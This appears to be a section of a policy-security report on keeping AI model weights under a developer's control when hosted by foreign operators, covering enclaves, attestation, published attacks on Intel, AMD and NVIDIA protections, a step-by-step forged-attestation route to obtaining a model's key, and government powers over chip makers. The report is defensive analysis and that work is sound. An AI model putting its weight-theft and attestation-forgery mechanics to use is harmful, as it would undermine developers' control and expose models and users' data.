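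Apple makes the chips, owns the servers and writes the software, so one company can use, copy, change and stop the model. Apple doesn't have to protect the model from an outside custodian. Its customers know more about what happens to their questions, but they couldn't keep the service running if Apple closed it.

### Laboratories and their landlords

Anthropic runs Claude on servers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft and other hosts. These hosts are custodians like the operator in B, but they are bound by contracts and answer to the same courts as the laboratories, and some own stakes in those laboratories.

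Amazon says its current servers, built on a design called the Nitro System, give its employees no way to log in and read a customer's memory. This protects a laboratory against a curious administrator, but less so against a decision by Amazon itself, because Amazon designed the system and controls the buildings.

In May 2024 OpenAI asked the industry for AI chips that could prove their identity and receive encrypted weights that only approved chips could decrypt. That request doesn't establish how OpenAI's own servers work. Similarly, the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't show how much of the design Anthropic applies to Claude.

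In 2025 this gap led to a public argument over Anthropic's security promises. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, set a standard called ASL-3 that was meant to protect weights against most thieves, including corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or attackers with the resources of a state. The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's data centre.

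One critic argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise. In his example, a senior Amazon executive sets out to take Claude's weights by manipulating a server's hardware in person until it writes them to a disk or exposes them on their way to memory. He said that nobody he had spoken to in computer security thought ordinary cloud data centres could withstand an attack by the executives who run them. He cited the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper as a guide to the changes Anthropic would need to make. He did not claim that Anthropic's defences were poor by ordinary standards.

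A defender was willing to believe that Anthropic was doing too little, but asked the critic which specific attack he expected to work. As the defender understood it, Claude's weights already ran inside a locked-down enclave that received keys only when needed, in buildings designed to limit what insiders could do. He presumed that the cloud companies had excellent protection against their own staff, because the same companies also run Top Secret systems for the US government. The critic replied that the Top Secret buildings might well be safe, but that Claude, as far as he knew, ran in normal ones.

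The reply seems right on that point, since security clearance for one building is little evidence about another. The rest of the dispute was partly about facts that outsiders didn't have. The defender was describing the enclaves as he understood them. If he was right, the executive would have to defeat the hardware, which is much harder than reading unprotected memory. Enclaves would also help less on servers that use Amazon's or Google's own AI chips, as some of Anthropic's do, because the host would also be the chip maker and the attestation would depend on trusting the host.

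They also read the promise differently. An Amazon executive is an outsider to Anthropic, and the policy covers partners' data centres, which both support the critic's reading. But an executive who can order work on the machines holding the weights looks much like the sophisticated insider the policy excluded. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by stating whether the exclusion applied to its hosts' employees.

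Amazon has little reason to steal Claude, because it sells access to the model and owns part of Anthropic. Those incentives may be enough between two American companies, but the company in A couldn't rely on them if the government of B could order the operator to copy the weights.

In the table, "documented" means that a company has described the feature in technical documentation or a security publication. The last column covers unpublished details and claims made only in marketing or press reports.

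| Deployment | Custodian | Key holder for the weights | What each can stop | Documented | Only marketing or press, or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected version | Customer | Almost certainly Google | Customer: the server. Google: the model, in about 30 minutes | Protected virtual machines, attestation, the 30-minute rule | Who issues the key, and which clock the machine uses |
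| Gemini, air-gapped version | Customer, on Google's hardware | Unpublished | Customer: the server. Google: new versions | Operation without a connection to Google | Confidential computing (press); key after a restart and any expiry date (unpublished) |
| Gemini from Cirrascale | Cirrascale or the customer | Unpublished | Custodian: the server. Google: new versions, perhaps restarts | Nothing specific to this offer | Weights only in memory, shutdown on tampering |
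| Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated (planned) | Local partner | Unpublished | Partner: the service and Google's updates. Google: perhaps nothing for 12 months | Up to 12 months without contact, according to press accounts of the specification | Whether those terms cover Gemini |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Cloud provider | Unpublished; the enclave holds the keys to prompts | Provider: the servers. Cohere: the model | Protection of prompts, remaining risks | How the weights reach the enclave |
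| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple | Apple: everything | Published server software, device checks | No separate key holder to identify |
| Claude and OpenAI's models on rented servers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other hosts | Presumably the laboratory | Host: the servers. Laboratory: its service | Amazon's limits on staff access, Anthropic's reference design | How far the working servers follow such designs |

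## Can a custodian with the hardware in its hands break the protection?

The operator in country B has physical access to its servers, so it can open the case, attach equipment to the circuit board and work on the machine for as long as it likes. The enclave hides the weights from the operator's software, and attestation keeps the real key away from an altered program. Both protections depend on the operator being unable to extract the secrets held in the processor, and processor manufacturers don't promise that.

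### What the vendors leave out

NVIDIA says that nobody with privileged access, including data-centre staff, should be able to see weights or keys "through normal platform control". But it lists physical attacks and side channels among the threats the technology doesn't cover. (Side channels are indirect signals, such as timing or power use, that reveal what a chip is doing.)

In October 2025 researchers read secrets out of AMD's and Intel's protected memory by attaching a device to it. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its protection for virtual machines. Intel wrote in its own notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such attacks remain out of scope.

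This exclusion makes sense for the customer the chip makers had in mind, a business that rents servers from a cloud company. That customer fears hackers and curious administrators but trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings. The company in country A can't do the same, because the operator guarding the building is the party it fears. NVIDIA's design for placing developers' models in customers' own buildings has the same gap.

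Buyers can easily miss the exclusion. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide that lists commercial products, repeats without comment a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

### An enclave broken for under $1,000

The device behind AMD's and Intel's notices is an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It lets an attacker record the traffic between memory and processor. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes building one for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

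The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. They extracted the key that the Intel processor's attestations depend on, even though the machine had every security update and Intel's system rated it fully trusted. With that key, the team could sign an attestation for any program on any computer.

The researchers then defeated NVIDIA's check without breaking an NVIDIA chip, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed the check while running with no protection. Whoever ran the machine could have read anything a customer sent to them.

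Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, prevents the host's software from reading even the encrypted contents of a protected virtual machine, but it does not stop a device that reads the memory from outside. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside such a virtual machine.

The attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on Schneier on Security, a security specialist's blog. That requirement would hinder a burglar, but the operator in B already controls the kernel.

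Two similar attacks had appeared a month earlier, both on older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an Intel machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked against both Intel and AMD with a device that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and names maintenance staff and state surveillance as examples of possible attackers. Battering RAM also got around the software fixes Intel and AMD had made for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team.

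### Why encrypted memory still leaks

The interposer sees only encrypted data, so the attacks depend on two weaknesses in how the processor encrypts it.

One weakness is that the memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, and these encrypt to K7 and Q2. An observer who learns that K7 means "yes" can read every later answer at that address without the key. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes how the WireTap team compiled such a dictionary and used it to work out a signing key.

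A dictionary works only where the data can take few values, as in certain steps of a signature. It would be of little use against the weights, which are long strings of varied numbers. But the operator in B does not need to read the weights this way if it can get the 32-byte key that decrypts them.

The other weakness is that the processor doesn't check whether memory returns the data most recently stored there. An attacker who controls the memory can return older encrypted data, and the processor will accept it as valid. The Battering RAM device does this by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

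Intel's older enclaves, on personal computers, varied the encryption with every write and could detect stale or altered data. But they supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, far less than a server needs. Intel gave up these protections to support one terabyte, because keeping a record of every write to that much memory would have slowed the machine. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption circuit through microcode, the low-level instructions that a manufacturer can update after sale. Processors already in use will therefore stay vulnerable.

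### What the operator can learn with the case closed

Some attacks need only software. RAND explained in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, because the file is large and the channel is slow. A key is a much easier target because it is so small. At one byte per second, the company's terabyte would take almost 32,000 years to leak, while the AES key that decrypts it would take 32 seconds.

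In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) acted as an operator who controls the host's software but never touches the hardware. The enclave and the host share parts of the processor, including caches, which hold recently used data. The host can't read the enclave's data there, but it can detect which parts of memory the enclave has used.

That was enough to recover users' questions. Before a language model processes a question, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or piece of a word in a table, and every lookup leaves a recognisable pattern of memory use. From a single recording, the team reconstructed questions that were on average 91.5 per cent similar to the originals for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 3. The tokenizer usually runs on the main processor, so protecting the GPU doesn't prevent this.

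Hornetz and colleagues found the problem on three generations of Intel's server processors. In November 2025 they warned Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The same method would show the operator in B what the bank was asking, but not the company's weights. A tokenizer that uses memory in the same pattern whatever the text is a software remedy. The team built one for Llama 3.2 and found the delay acceptable.

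In a second test they recovered a secret AES key from a program that used lookup tables for encryption. Well-written software avoids such tables, so their absence is one more thing for the company in A to check before it approves the program that decrypts its weights.

Software attacks have also broken the protection on AMD's processors. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) used the host's ability to move a protected machine's memory. The processor re-encrypts the data deterministically at each new address, which let them work out the contents, including passwords and cryptographic keys.

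The most serious software attack, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extracted the secret seed from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. These processors use the seed to derive the keys that sign their attestations, so an operator who has it can forge attestations without opening the case.

### One forged attestation is enough

Suppose the operator in B has the signing key of one genuine processor. The operator writes an ordinary program that runs outside any enclave. When the key service in A sends its nonce, the program signs a report containing that nonce, the approved measurement and a public key whose private half the operator holds. The operator knows the measurement because both parties agreed on the program. A genuine GPU elsewhere supplies the other report.

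Every check passes, so the key service sends the model's key to something that only appears to be an enclave. The operator can then decrypt the terabyte of weights already on its disks, and the log in A records another routine launch.

Once the operator has stolen the weights, the company can't get them back. Intel could revoke the processor's certificate, and the company could remove the program from its list and stop renewing leases, but the stolen copy needs no certificate and runs outside the program that enforces the lease. The operator can use, copy and change it. The company then controls only the models it hasn't sent yet, which are all a later patch can protect.

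An operator that keeps the encrypted file can also try to get the key with a forged attestation later, once somebody publishes a flaw in a processor that the key service still accepts. When the company retires a model, it can prevent this by deleting the key. While the model is in service, the key has to exist, and every release of the key has to withstand the best attack the operator knows at that moment.

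### From the test bench to the most advanced models

Nobody has publicly shown a custodian extracting a leading laboratory's model this way. The researchers worked on their own machines and attacked test programs and blockchain services. One target was BuilderNet, which relies on Intel's enclaves and handles millions of dollars a month for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

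The closest published result on model weights is HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights from encrypted data, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

An attacker would still face real obstacles in going from these tests to stealing weights. A GPU's fast memory sits in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer, and none of the memory attacks above reads weights from a GPU. They target the main processor, which receives the key first. Attacking the processor is enough for the forgery, but it does not show how well the GPU itself would resist attack. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels and hard for independent researchers to study, because its designs are secret. If so, the lack of published attacks on GPUs is weak evidence that they are secure.

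Google's connected version of Gemini is the commercial arrangement most exposed to these attacks. The customer owns the server, and TEE.fail defeated the checks on the server's combination of Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. If the key comes from Google, a forged attestation would also get past the 30-minute heartbeat, because Google's service would have no sign of the forgery. Google may well have unadvertised defences. Its technicians install every machine, so it could easily record which processors it has approved and refuse all others.

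Cost has probably not kept custodians from breaking the protection. A few academics did it with used equipment, and a state laboratory would have far more money and people. A better explanation is that few valuable models have yet gone to custodians with a motive to steal them, and that existing ones have contracts and reputations to lose. A successful theft might also stay secret.

### Better memory and lists of approved chips

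The direct fix would be to restore two protections from Intel's older enclaves, encryption that changes with every write and a check for stale data. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for this unrealistic, noting that Intel discontinued the older design partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into providing these protections at server scale.

New hardware encrypts more connections. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, encrypts every link between them, according to VentureBeat. Chuang and colleagues tested only Intel's and AMD's processors, so their results don't show how well this rack would hold up. The memory they broke was also encrypted, so the rack's protection depends on whether its encryption varies with each write.

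Until better memory is available, a key holder can restrict which chips may request the key. Each of these server processors has a unique identifier, and the maker's certificate links that identifier to the processor's signing key. Under Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for each machine it manages, and whoever checks an attestation also checks that the identifier matches. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The organisation can exclude a compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker.

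AMD lets registered cloud companies sign attestations with a key that identifies them. Intel has a similar mechanism. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for a signed statement of who owns a particular machine.

If the company in A approved only the servers it had seen installed in B, the operator could no longer forge attestations by buying a used processor and extracting its key. But if the operator extracted the key from one of the approved servers, which it also holds, the forged attestations would carry an approved identifier. Sakurai's scheme explicitly assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for physical security. With Intel's and AMD's versions, a customer likewise learns who runs the machine but must decide whether that party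 is honest.

A list also doesn't protect secrets that an attacker reads directly from a genuine enclave. Chuang and colleagues showed this with Secret, a blockchain network whose members share one master key inside their enclaves. They extracted a private key from a member's enclave and could use it to obtain the master key, without needing the processor's attestation key. The enclave in B also generates a private key, to receive the model's key from A, and an attacker could try to read it the same way.

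Proof of location has the same limitation. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. A majority must vote to add a machine, and members may have to inspect it in person or attach a radio tag that shows tampering. This helps someone who wants to know that a server is in a guarded data centre and not in a stranger's garage, but the company in A already knows that its servers are in B's data centre.

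### Casings that erase the key

Banks keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that erase their contents when someone tries to open them. Gekker and colleagues propose the same for models, arguing that existing enclaves were never built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. Their "secure weight module" would hold an AI chip and the weights in a casing that detects intrusion and erases its contents. It would have no operating system and would accept only requests to run the model.

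The module doesn't exist yet. Existing security modules contain fairly simple chips, but this one would have to enclose what amounts to a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues want it to slow the chip by less than 10 per cent. The American standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written with attacks by states in mind, and leading firms estimate that casings able to resist them would take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years.

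RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for AI developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) summarises the highest, SL5, as the level at which a system could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. SecurityWeek reported that the measures RAND wanted developed include hardware that decrypts the weights for use and never releases them in readable form, and that such measures could take five years. An enclave whose key can be extracted with a $1,000 device does not provide that protection.

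*SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version contains 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, which take years to prepare. A laboratory that runs its own data centre can work on all three. In the running example, the operator in B provides the building and hires the staff, so only the hardware would protect the company in A from the operator.

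The best evidence that hardware protection can hold up against the hardware's owner comes from game consoles. The Xbox One ran only software that Microsoft had approved. Microsoft sold millions of the consoles to people who could open them at home, some of whom badly wanted to run their own software. According to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, the console went on sale in November 2013 and the first major public hack came in March 2026, more than twelve years later. Hackers broke its predecessor, the Xbox 360, within a few years of launch.

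Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's security by briefly disturbing its power supply at two precise moments during startup, which made the processor skip parts of its own security checks. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, Microsoft had disabled the debugging connections and added random delays to make timing harder, and finding the right moments took between about 100,000 and several million restarts. Microsoft can't correct the flaw in consoles already sold because the faulty code is built permanently into the chip. The hack doesn't work on the later One S and One X, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*.

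The protection on Microsoft's console lasted twelve years, which is longer than any current model is likely to stay valuable. AMD's Zen 5 server processors went on sale in October 2024, and TEE.fail broke their protection a year later. Much of the difference is probably because Microsoft designed its console to resist the person holding it, while AMD's threat model excluded that person from the start.

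But the console record includes only publicly known breaks. A state that broke the Xbox One in 2016 would have had no reason to announce it. An intelligence service seeking a leading AI model also has a larger budget than a hobbyist seeking free games. And the console had only one chip to protect, while a very large model requires protecting several GPUs and the links between them.

An online key service would make a search like Gaasedelen's harder on the real target, because a server that must request its key from A at every start can't restart a million times without the company noticing. The operator could instead practise on identical machines that hold no model, and attack the real one only when the method worked reliably.

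### If the state controls the building

So far the custodian has been a company, which can lose customers and be sued. If B's government takes over the data centre or orders the operator to cooperate, the strength of the defences changes.

| Defence | Does it survive? | What the state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption that varies and detects stale data | In part | Attack the processor itself, for instance through its power supply |
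| List of approved chips | No | Extract the signing key from a listed machine |
| Proof of location | No | Leave the machine where it is and open it there |
| Casing that erases the key | For an unknown time | Practise on other units, or tamper with one before delivery |
| Inspectors or the owner's staff | Only as an alarm | Expel or detain them |
| Weights spread over sites | Yes, if the other sites are out of reach | Train a replacement for the missing part |

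On-site inspectors would protect better against a company than against a state. Gekker and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two or more inspectors full time at every operating reactor site, as a model for checking on AI companies. The company in A could send its own technicians to B to watch the servers and cut the power if anybody opened one. The technicians would also have to watch any cleaning staff. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a Japanese bank's London office and installed devices that recorded what the staff typed.

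A government can send the technicians home, but the company would then know that something is wrong. That warning is useful if it comes before the attack, because fitting a device between a processor and its memory normally means switching the server off. The server then needs a new key release to restart, which the company can refuse. A government would therefore want to prepare at least one server before anyone became suspicious. The company could make this harder by releasing keys only at scheduled launches, after its technicians had inspected the machines.

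This precaution wouldn't stop a software attack on a server that was already running. If soldiers occupied the building without cutting the power, the weights would still be in the GPUs' memory, and the state would have until the lease expired to extract them. This is a reason to keep leases short.

The company could run most of the model's layers in B and a few on its own servers in A. This protection wouldn't depend on the chips. Even if the operator broke every enclave in its hall, it would have to train substitutes for the missing layers to get a complete model. Martic, Leike and colleagues measured how much training this takes. The fewer layers the company kept in A, the less the operator would have to replace.

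Each new token would have to travel to A and back. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, a user would get at most 20 tokens a second, which is fast enough to read along with. The company could stop the service at once by shutting down its own servers, but a broken connection would stop it too. The intermediate results for every question would also cross the border, so the arrangement wouldn't suit a bank whose data must stay in B.

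## What power do the chip maker and its government keep?

The company in country A sends a key to the operator's servers in country B only because a chip maker vouches for them. The certificate for each processor's signing key leads back to a master certificate that the maker controls. Every attestation depends on these certificates and on secrets built into the chip, which together form the root of trust. By using an enclave, the company trusts the operator less but relies more on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, and on any government that can give those firms orders.

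### What the maker can do

The maker keeps several powers after it sells a chip. It signs updates to the firmware and microcode, and the processor is meant to reject any update without that signature. It can publish reference values, the measurements that genuine firmware should produce, so that a key service can compare a chip's measurements with them. Intel and NVIDIA run online services that check attestations for customers. A maker can also revoke the certificate of one chip or of a whole generation.

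| Power | Could it open the weights? | Could it stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying chips | Yes, by certifying a key that no chip protects | Only on machines that still need a certificate |
| Signing firmware and microcode | Yes, with an update that reads the enclave, if somebody installs it | Yes, with an update that disables the confidential mode, if somebody installs it |
| Publishing reference values | Only together with bad firmware, by listing it as sound | Yes, by withdrawing a value, if the key service follows the list |
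| Running the attestation service | Yes, by approving a fake enclave, if the key service relies on it | Yes, by not answering |
| Revoking a chip or a generation | No | Yes, from the next key request, if the key service checks for revocation |

None of these powers alone gives the maker the weights, because the encrypted file is in B. If the maker certified a key kept on an ordinary laptop, whoever had the laptop could pass every check and receive the model's key, but would still need the operator's terabyte of encrypted weights. The maker and the operator could open the model together, and so could a government with power over both. The company's list of approved chips would not prevent this, because the maker writes the chip's identifier into each certificate and could reuse one already on the list.

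The chip maker can stop the model only if the key service honors its revocations and requires its updates. The company in A could ignore a revocation and keep releasing keys, but it might then send one to a compromised chip. The operator can decline a firmware update, but a careful key service refuses machines with outdated firmware, so the operator would lose access to the key.

Makers can be slow to use revocation. According to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines still passed Intel's attestation as trusted in 2022, months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. Revoking a whole generation of chips would cut off every honest customer who owns them, which probably explains some of the delay.

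### A forged signature on AMD's updates

In September 2024 Google's security team told AMD that the team had found a way to make AMD processors run microcode that AMD had not written. The processors checked each update's signature, but the check relied on a weak hash.

A proper hash needs no key, but AMD had used CMAC as one, and CMAC is designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows that key can change one part of the input and adjust another so that the result stays the same. A toy version multiplies the first number by a secret 5, adds the second number, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The inputs 3 and 7 give 22. Someone who knows the 5 can replace the 3 with 10 and calculate that the second number must be 69, because 50 + 69 = 119, which also leaves a remainder of 22.

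Every processor that makes the same check needs the same secret key, so one leak exposes them all. According to Google's explanation, reproduced in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in a NIST publication, and AMD reused it until at least Zen 4. With that key, Google's team made its own public key that the processor accepted as AMD's, and updates with the same signature as a genuine one.

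An attacker needed administrator control of the host, which the operator in B has. As a demonstration, Google changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4. Google kept this safe by also marking each number as invalid, which well-written software checks for, but a hostile update could have left the mark out. The enclave in B needs random numbers to generate the key pair it uses to receive the model's key. An operator who could predict those numbers could work out the private key and read the reply from A.

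AMD sent its customers a fix in December 2024, and Google disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. The fix replaced the weak hash with a secure one. It also updated a separate security processor on the chip, so that the new check is in place before the main processor can load a tampered update. Once customers update the machine's startup software and reboot, as AMD instructs, a protected virtual machine can confirm the fix in its attestation report. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April 2025. Ubuntu, whose Linux system runs on many servers, still advises that a full fix requires an update from the machine's manufacturer.

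The company in A can therefore protect itself by refusing its key to any machine whose report doesn't show the fix. Before December 2024, AMD and Google knew of the flaw but the company didn't, so it could not have protected itself this way.

The flaw also shows roughly what AMD could do on purpose, because a genuine signature works at least as well as a forged one. Unmitigated Risk describes a similar case from March 2026, in which a researcher who could run his own microcode on an older Intel processor extracted a root key. Intel can't replace that key because it is fixed in the hardware.

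### Orders to sign and orders to decrypt

A government can try to use the maker's signature by ordering the maker to sign something. The best-known attempt followed the mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had a warrant to search a locked iPhone that one of the killers had used. It wanted to guess the passcode, but the phone might erase its data after too many wrong guesses, and the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. The US Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* argued that Apple had "the exclusive technical means" to help.

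On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the Central District of California issued the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to disable the phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and remove any delay that the software added between guesses. A four-digit passcode would then have taken at most 10,000 guesses. The judge suggested that Apple provide a signed software file carrying the phone's unique identifier, so that it would run only on that phone. The order allowed Apple to do the work on its own premises and give the FBI remote access.

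Apple asked the court to withdraw the order. On 28 March, prosecutors announced in the US Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* (2016) that they had got into the phone without Apple's help, and the judge vacated the order. In a separate New York case, another magistrate judge had refused a similar request on 29 February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. He held that the All Writs Act, the law both requests relied on, did not authorise it. The government appealed, but then somebody supplied that phone's passcode. Neither case produced a ruling from a higher court, so it remains unclear whether an American court can use that law to compel a company to sign software.

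Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting creates the keys to a user's online backups on the user's own devices. Apple never holds those keys, so it can't open the backups even when it receives a lawful request, as The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sent Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain a way of decrypting data. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that the order covered backups worldwide.

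Apple withdrew the setting from British users the next month. Martin (2026) concludes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied with the notice in this way. After American objections, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand for a back door into Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported a new order in September, limited to British users.

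Apple's legal challenge is ongoing. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges of the tribunal that hears such cases, explain that a change of circumstances ended Apple's first claim and that Apple began a second in July 2026. In November they confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, something ministers had refused to confirm for almost two years. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a full hearing should follow in the first half of 2027.

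Secrecy may matter more to the company in A than the legal outcome does. Apple could fight the American order in public, but Britain restricted whom it could tell about the notice. The judges quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress say Britain let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president but barred it from giving Congress the details. A chip maker under an order like Britain's could not warn the key holders who rely on its certificates.

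### What an order to a chip maker or cloud host could achieve

A court could adapt the order that Apple resisted to a server with little change. It could require the chip maker to sign microcode that runs on only one processor and copies out the contents of that processor's enclave. The operator would install the microcode, and other customers' chips would be unaffected. The key service would notice only if the attestation report showed an unfamiliar microcode version, and the maker could probably avoid that because it controls what counts as a genuine report.

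A false certificate would be even simpler. The maker would only have to sign a few hundred bytes, without writing or testing new software. Investigators who had the encrypted file could then request the key from A by posing as an approved enclave. A key service that came online only for scheduled launches would not answer such a request.

A government order to a cloud host achieves less than one to the chip maker, unless the host also runs the key-management service. A host that controls only the servers could copy the encrypted weights, record traffic and cut the power. Amazon and Google also design some of their own AI chips, so for models running on those chips, a single order to the company could cover both the machine and the signature used to verify it.

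The British case suggests how a government responds when a company has made itself unable to comply. Apple held no key to the protected backups, and the government demanded that it maintain access. A chip maker that destroyed its copies of every chip's secrets would still have the key it uses to sign updates and certificates, and it would need that key to fix the next flaw like AMD's.

### China's questions to NVIDIA

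Chip buyers worry that the maker's government will use these powers against them. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market (Fortune, 2025). The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. According to TRT World, it also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator named no expert and described no mechanism. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

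NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It later published a longer post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. The post argued that a built-in off switch would be a gift to hackers, cited the Clipper chip as a warning, and compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

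Nobody has publicly shown that NVIDIA's denial is false, and a secret switch would risk ruining a company that sells worldwide. But NVIDIA could be telling the truth and still have every power in the table above. The switch that China's regulator feared would stop the chip from working at all. A revoked GPU keeps computing but no longer passes attestation, so its owner can't get keys from anyone who checks.

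### American plans for location checks

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. A text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the government one year after enactment to require that exported chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The mechanism need not be in the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version that also allows periodic inspections, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection.

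The strictest option would require the GPU to answer a network ping from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the ping can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would have to sign its answer, or any nearby computer could reply in its place. The check would depend on the same root of trust as attestation, and a smuggler who extracted the chip's signing key could leave a cheap computer in the permitted country to answer in its place.

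The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the association's technical objection is weak. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law separately objects that a mandatory location feature would itself add vulnerabilities to the chips.

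The act was not law in early December 2026. Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, along with two other chip-security bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of tighter controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

A location check can't decrypt the weights, and by itself it can't stop a model from running. It would be able to stop one if the chip or the key service refused to work without a recent response from an approved location. Adding that requirement would be a small change once the check existed, and a buyer in B would have reason to ask who could make it.

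### Two locks under one government

Suppose the servers in B use chips from a maker in A. The operator then needs both the company's key and the maker's certificates, and A's government can give orders about both. A one-year lease from the company therefore protects the operator less than it seems to, even if the company fully intends to honour it. If A's government had the chips revoked and told the company to respect the revocation, machines already running would continue until the lease ended, but any server that restarted would fail its attestation and get no key.

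The chip lock can also block other developers' models. If the operator switched to an encrypted model from a developer in a third country, that developer's key service would check the same chip maker's certificates and might refuse the same machines. A model that anyone may download would still run, because it needs no key.

The bank in B also has reason to worry, because A's government could order an update that makes genuine enclaves copy the bank's questions into their lease-renewal messages, which the operator carries but can't read. The operator could at least limit the size of those messages, since a renewal needs very little data.

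The company in A is safer with chips from its own country, because the government that could compel a false certificate is then its own, not the operator's. With chips from B, the operator's government would control both the building and the signature on the certificate, leaving the company with no technical protection.

### Ways to depend less on one maker

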